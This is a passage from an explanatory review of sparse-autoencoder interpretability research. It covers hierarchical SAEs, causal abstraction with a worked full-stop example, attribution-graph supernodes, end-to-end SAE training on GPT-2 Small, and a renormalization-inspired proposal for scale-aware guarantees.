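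Grandien and colleagues describe the inconsistent strengths as "soft" absorption, in which the parent stays on but weakens as its child gets stronger. In the two measures behind this diagnosis, strength counts as evidence that a concept is present. But in an SAE, a latent's strength is how much of its direction goes into the reconstruction. If a model always represents "dog" with strength 1, and what distinguishes corgis from other dogs with a strength that varies between 1 and 3, the child will be at least as strong as the parent and their strengths won't correlate, even though neither latent has absorbed anything.

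The H-SAE met the requirements on joint firing that its gate enforces, but its hierarchy made little sense. A child's images are a subset of its parent's, yet they were nearly always more varied. The H-SAE therefore scored near zero on whether children are more specific than their parents, whereas random links would score 0.5. The typical images of two random H-SAE latents also had a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.58 to 0.65 in the other SAEs.

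These results are a serious warning about the design, but the test put it at a disadvantage. To keep the total number of latents equal, the researchers gave the H-SAE only 361 parents, with 32 active on each image, so the average parent fired on about 9% of images. In a language H-SAE with 16,384 parents, the average parent fires on about 0.2% of tokens, so it can be much more specific even without its children. A fairer test would also match the number of parents or the amount of compute.

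### Imposed and recovered structure

The number of links in an H-SAE is not evidence about the network, because the researchers who train the H-SAE choose how many parents it has and how many children each parent gets. Each of the 361 parents had exactly 16 children under every seed. The network affects only what the latents respond to. The children also look nested even if they are meaningless, because a gate lets them activate only when their parent does.

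The designers address this problem differently. Muchane and colleagues justify their two levels with Park and colleagues' findings about language models, and observe that sub-latents fire only weakly when they are irrelevant. Cao and colleagues let training redistribute the children, but acknowledge that some links still fail their reconstruction condition. Shen and colleagues have the strongest answer, because their method can leave a feature without a parent and often does. But their graph also shapes the dictionary through the extra loss term, so later agreement between the two results partly from training.

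Data with known categories can provide a check. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) used a two-level SAE modelled on the H-SAE to find ingredients and their variants, such as apples and red apples, in artificial kitchen scenes. A second network trained on the discovered labels scored 0.80 at identifying the known ingredients and 0.79 at identifying the variants, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers left out discovered concepts that matched no known one well, so these scores don't show how many of the SAE's links were spurious.

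Finding links after training avoids imposing a shape on the hierarchy, though the outcome still depends on the linking rule. The decent results for ordinary SAEs fit Peng and colleagues' view that a large enough dictionary needs no built-in hierarchy. As a compromise, Grandien and colleagues suggest that researchers fix the upper levels and discover the lower ones. Their graphs were similar in size across all three seeds, but this doesn't show that the same parents had the same children.

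Some recovered links do seem to come from the network. In the nested-sparsity SAE for CLIP, one parent covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. These look different, but captions use the word "pool" for all of them, and CLIP learned from captions. Someone designing a hierarchy of images would be unlikely to group them.

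## Whether coarse and fine features have the same effects on the model

Researchers can compare latents' firing patterns and directions without changing anything inside the network. To explain or steer a model, they also need to know what happens when they switch a latent off or turn it up. A map can meet the four conditions set out earlier and still send two fine latents with opposite effects to the same coarse latent.

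### A square that has to commute

Suppose we want to add 17 and 25 but only care about tens. If we add and then round down, we get 40, but if we round down first, we get 30. Arithmetic on tens is therefore not a fully faithful summary of ordinary addition. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in a general theory of when a simple causal model summarises a detailed one.

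A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An intervention overrides some of these rules, for example by fixing a latent's strength at zero. The theory requires a translation, ω, that turns interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simple one, and another, τ, that does the same for states.

```
change to fine latents  --- run fine model --->  fine result
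          |                                           |
          | ω                                         | τ
          v                                           v
change to coarse latent -- run coarse model -->  coarse result
```

The square commutes if both routes from the top left to the bottom right give the same answer:

τ(fine result after I) = coarse result after ω(I)

for every intervention I that ω translates. For dictionaries, this means that changing a coarse latent and running the network should have the same result as making the matching changes to its fine latents. Some fine changes may have no coarse counterpart, and the definition ignores those.

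Squares that commute exactly can be chained. If the map from a wide dictionary to a medium one passes the test, and the map from the medium one to a narrow one does too, then their composite also passes.

In a stricter version, constructive abstraction, each high-level variable stands for a cluster of low-level variables. The clusters can't overlap, though some low-level variables may belong to none. A Golden Gate Bridge latent could then belong to the cluster for San Francisco or the one for tourist attractions, but not both. Geiger and colleagues credit Beckers and Halpern (2019), among others, with explicitly introducing constructive abstraction.

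### Two kinds of full stop

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes two latents in a dictionary for GPT-2 Small. One fires on full stops and newlines in technical writing and promotes words such as "Additionally" and "Specifically". The other fires on full stops in recipes and promotes "Then" and "Afterwards". Suppose a narrower dictionary has one latent for full stops in both kinds of text.

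In an example with invented numbers, the activation vector is (2, 1) at a full stop in a recipe and (2, −1) at a full stop in a manual, and the two cases are equally common. The fine latents point along these two vectors, and the coarse latent points along their average, (2, 0). For simplicity, the directions are not normalised, so every active latent has strength 1. The model's preference for "Then" over "Specifically" is twice the second coordinate, and its preference for a capitalised next word is 1.5 times the first.

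| Change at a full stop in a recipe | "Then" over "Specifically" | Capitalised next word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| Subtract the coarse latent's contribution | 2 | 0 |
| Subtract the recipe latent's contribution | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the recipe latent with the manual latent | −2 | 3 |

Removing the coarse latent has no effect on the choice between "Then" and "Specifically". Removing the active fine latent lowers this preference by 2 in a recipe and raises it by 2 in a manual, so the average effect is also zero. Comparing only the averages would hide this difference between the two levels.

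No single setting of the coarse latent can replace both fine latents, because a strength of 1 would have to mean a preference of 2 in recipes and −2 in manuals. Yet the map from fine to coarse appears to meet the earlier conditions perfectly, since the firing patterns add up exactly and the average of the fine directions is the coarse direction.

If the coarse model could use the kind of text as a separate input, it would correctly predict 2 in recipes and −2 in manuals, as long as nobody intervened on the latents. The last row of the table shows what Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention, which runs the model on one input but gives some variables the values they would have on another. The swap leaves the coarse strength at 1 and the text is still a recipe, so the coarse model predicts no change, but the preference falls by 4.

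The coarse latent fully explains the effect on capitalisation, because the two fine latents affect it equally. Geiger and colleagues make a related point with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, naming crimson as the cause is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Whether the coarse or the fine latent is the better explanation therefore depends on the effect being explained.

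Geiger and colleagues also break abstraction into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. In this example, the loss comes from the third operation, which replaces (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a single strength of 1. Merging the two full-stop latents into one variable loses nothing if its value is still a pair of strengths.

### Finding the matching change

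Absorption makes it harder to choose the matching change. Suppose we switch off a narrow dictionary's latent for words beginning with S on the token "short". In a wider dictionary with absorption, the parent latent is already inactive on that token, so the matching change must alter the "short" latent's contribution. As in the earlier repair of an absorbed parent, the change should alter only the part along the direction for S.

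Ordinary interventions, which fix a variable's whole value, can't express this. Geiger and colleagues generalise the theory to include interventions that modify the value a variable would otherwise have had. One of their examples fixes a single digit of a number and leaves the others unchanged. They do this mainly because features often involve overlapping sets of neurons, which earlier versions couldn't treat as separate variables.

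Another problem with SAEs is that after a researcher changes a latent's strength, the encoder may compute different strengths from the resulting activations. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, strengths of 1, 1 and 1 add up to the zero vector, for which the encoder would give all three latents a strength of zero. Researchers therefore have to specify whether an intervention test compares the strengths they set or those the encoder computes afterwards.

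We shouldn't expect exact agreement in a large network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes interpretability research on such networks as aiming for approximate causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues' version requires choosing a measure of distance between the two results, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic such as the average.

The reported error depends on the statistic used. Rounding before adding gives an answer that is 10 too low whenever the last digits sum to ten or more, which happens for 45% of pairs of last digits. The average error is therefore 4.5, but the largest is 10. An earlier definition by Beckers and colleagues uses the largest error rather than the average.

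The gap can be wider for latents. If 90% of the full stops came from recipes, a coarse model would predict the average preference, 1.6. It would be off by 0.4 in recipes and 3.6 in manuals, for an average error of 0.72. That error would look acceptable even though the coarse model got the sign wrong for every manual.

### Supernodes

An attribution graph, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, traces how the active latents in a language model's layers affect one another and the output on a single prompt. The latents come from a relative of the SAE that predicts a model component's output from its input. Several latents in a graph often seem to mean nearly the same thing, partly because of splitting, so researchers group these fine latents instead of matching them to coarse ones.

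The researchers group such latents by hand into supernodes, based on the texts that activate them and their connections in the graph. A supernode for Texas might contain several latents that respond to Texas in different contexts. To test a supernode, they change the strengths of its latents together, for example by switching them all off, and check whether the other supernodes and the output change as the graph predicts.

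Changing a supernode's latents together is an intervention test, but it covers only some of the possible changes. Suppose a supernode has two latents, both at strength 1, which change an output by 3 and −1 per unit of strength. Their total effect is 2, and halving both strengths reduces it to 1, as expected if the supernode were a single variable. Raising the first latent's strength to 1.5 and lowering the second's to 0.5 leaves the total strength unchanged but doubles the effect to 4. Changing the latents together therefore tests their combined effect, but not whether they are interchangeable, which changes that keep the total strength constant would test.

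Working on one prompt at a time also avoids the problem with full stops. In a recipe, only the recipe latent is active, so the manual latent doesn't appear in the graph and can't cancel the recipe latent's effect. But the same supernode may have the opposite effect on another prompt. If a supernode passes its test on one prompt, that is good evidence about that prompt, but it doesn't establish a map between dictionaries.

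### Training on the model's output

Since ordinary SAE training ignores the model's predictions, Braun and colleagues trained end-to-end SAEs, which replace the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the network and compare the resulting predictions with the original ones:

loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

Here y is the model's original probability distribution over next tokens, ŷ is the distribution with the reconstruction inserted, and KL measures how much the two differ. The second term is the usual L1 penalty. The language model stays fixed.

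The network could produce similar predictions from the reconstruction by a different computation. To discourage this, a second version adds the squared differences between the original and altered activations at all later layers. Braun and colleagues trained both versions and ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 46,080 latents each. At layer 6, they compared three SAEs that harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts:

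| | Ordinary | End-to-end | End-to-end with later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average active latents per token | 69 | 28 | 37 |
| Latents in use | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Increase in prediction loss | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE for a similar result, and a wider dictionary or more training data didn't noticeably help. This is strong evidence that ordinary SAEs use many latents for details that matter little for prediction. However, end-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long.

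Training an SAE to match only the model's output was not enough to determine its latents. The plain end-to-end SAE produced later-layer activations very different from the original model's, and its latents changed substantially with the random seed. The version that also matched later layers was much more stable. Two dictionaries can therefore preserve the same predictions without having corresponding latents.

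To estimate splitting, Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. The average was 0.04 higher in the ordinary SAE than in the version with later layers, and 0.166 higher than in the plain end-to-end SAE. They treat this only as a proxy. Within each type of SAE, it unexpectedly rose as fewer latents were in use, so it probably reflects sparsity as well as splitting.

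The latents themselves are more informative. The researchers plotted the directions from the ordinary SAE and the version with later layers on one map and examined several regions:

| What most latents in the region respond to or promote | Ordinary | End-to-end with later layers |
|---|---|---|
| "By" or "from" | 31 | 20 |
| "At" | 19 | 11 |
| Words that open a new sentence or paragraph (two regions) | 75 | 22 |
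| The marker between documents | 2 | 48 |

In the first region, the ordinary SAE had separate latents for contexts such as "led by", "stop by" and "Directed by", while the end-to-end latents fired on "by" or "from" in many different contexts. Much of this splitting therefore seems unnecessary for reproducing the model's predictions. But the end-to-end SAE had many more latents for the marker between documents, so training on the output reduces splitting for some features and increases it for others.

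The third row is harder to interpret because it includes the latents for full stops in recipes and in technical writing, which promote different words. That difference should matter for prediction, yet the end-to-end SAE had far fewer such latents. It may represent the full stop and the kind of text with separate latents that fire together, which would fit Till's account of combinations, but the researchers didn't test this.

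At layer 10, the difference was much larger. One region contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and two from the end-to-end one. These latents had no obvious common meaning, but all pointed away from the direction in which the activations vary most. To test whether that direction affected the model's predictions, Braun and colleagues replaced each activation's component along it with the component from another text, at every position except the first. The predictions barely changed. The KL divergence was 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 directions of greatest variation.

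An ordinary dictionary can therefore represent a direction faithfully even when most of the variation along that direction has almost no effect on the output. However, end-to-end training only checks that the whole reconstruction gives the right predictions on ordinary text. It doesn't perform the intervention test, which changes one coarse latent and its fine counterparts and compares the results.

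### Which details can be ignored?

Physicists face a similar problem when they describe a gas or a magnet without tracking every particle. They use renormalization to remove fine detail step by step, adjusting the remaining description so that its large-scale predictions stay correct. Quantities whose influence grows as the description gets coarser are called relevant, and those whose influence shrinks are called irrelevant.

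In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose applying this framework to neural networks. One of their motivating examples is a latent for scientists that splits into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. But they don't think dictionary width is the right scale, because a good description should follow a scale that the network has learned. Finding such a scale is an open problem.

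Under their proposal, a researcher first chooses what to preserve, such as performance on a task or a sign of dangerous behaviour, and how much error to accept. The method would then return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a limit on the influence of everything it had left out. In symbols, the ideal guarantee is

|X(h + u) − X(h)| ≤ ε

where h is the network's internal state, u is any change confined to the ignored details, X is the chosen measurement and ε is the permitted error.

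In the full-stop example, the ignored detail is the second coordinate. Changing it never affects the preference for a capitalised word, so the guarantee holds with ε = 0. Changing it by t shifts the preference for "Then" by 2t, so the guarantee holds for that preference only if t never exceeds ε/2. The same fine latents can therefore be safe to merge for one purpose but not for another.

Limiting the effect of each ignored latent on X wouldn't be enough, because the effects can add up. If each could change X by at most 0.05 and 30 were active, together they could change it by up to 1.5. Greenspan and colleagues want the coarse features to contain nearly all the information about X, so that the fine ones can make little further difference. They think a probabilistic version of this is more achievable than a strict limit that covers every case.

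Compared with causal abstraction, the proposal would add a scale, a sequence of progressively coarser descriptions, and numerical bounds on error. It is still a research agenda, and Greenspan and colleagues leave to future work both of its main products, a toy model with a known hierarchy and a general tool for real networks. The results they review include pruning a small autoencoder by discarding parameters that the data can't determine, but none puts a bound on the effect of merging split latents in a language model.

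They are also encouraged by Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs, which they say find the same coarse-to-fine structure in different ways. This is weak evidence that the structure is in the network, because both methods favour latents that explain a lot early on, and Grandien and colleagues recovered no hierarchy from matching pursuit SAEs on CLIP.

Greenspan and colleagues say the approach could fail if the chosen scale doesn't match the network's own, or if the cutoff removes details that a computation needs. They also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, a term from physics for quantities that seem to fade as the description gets coarser but still affect large-scale behaviour.

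At layer 10, Braun and colleagues changed a direction that their end-to-end SAE mostly ignored and measured the effect on the output. This resembles an empirical check of the proposed guarantee, but the replacement values came from ordinary text, so the result doesn't bound the effect of more extreme values along that direction.
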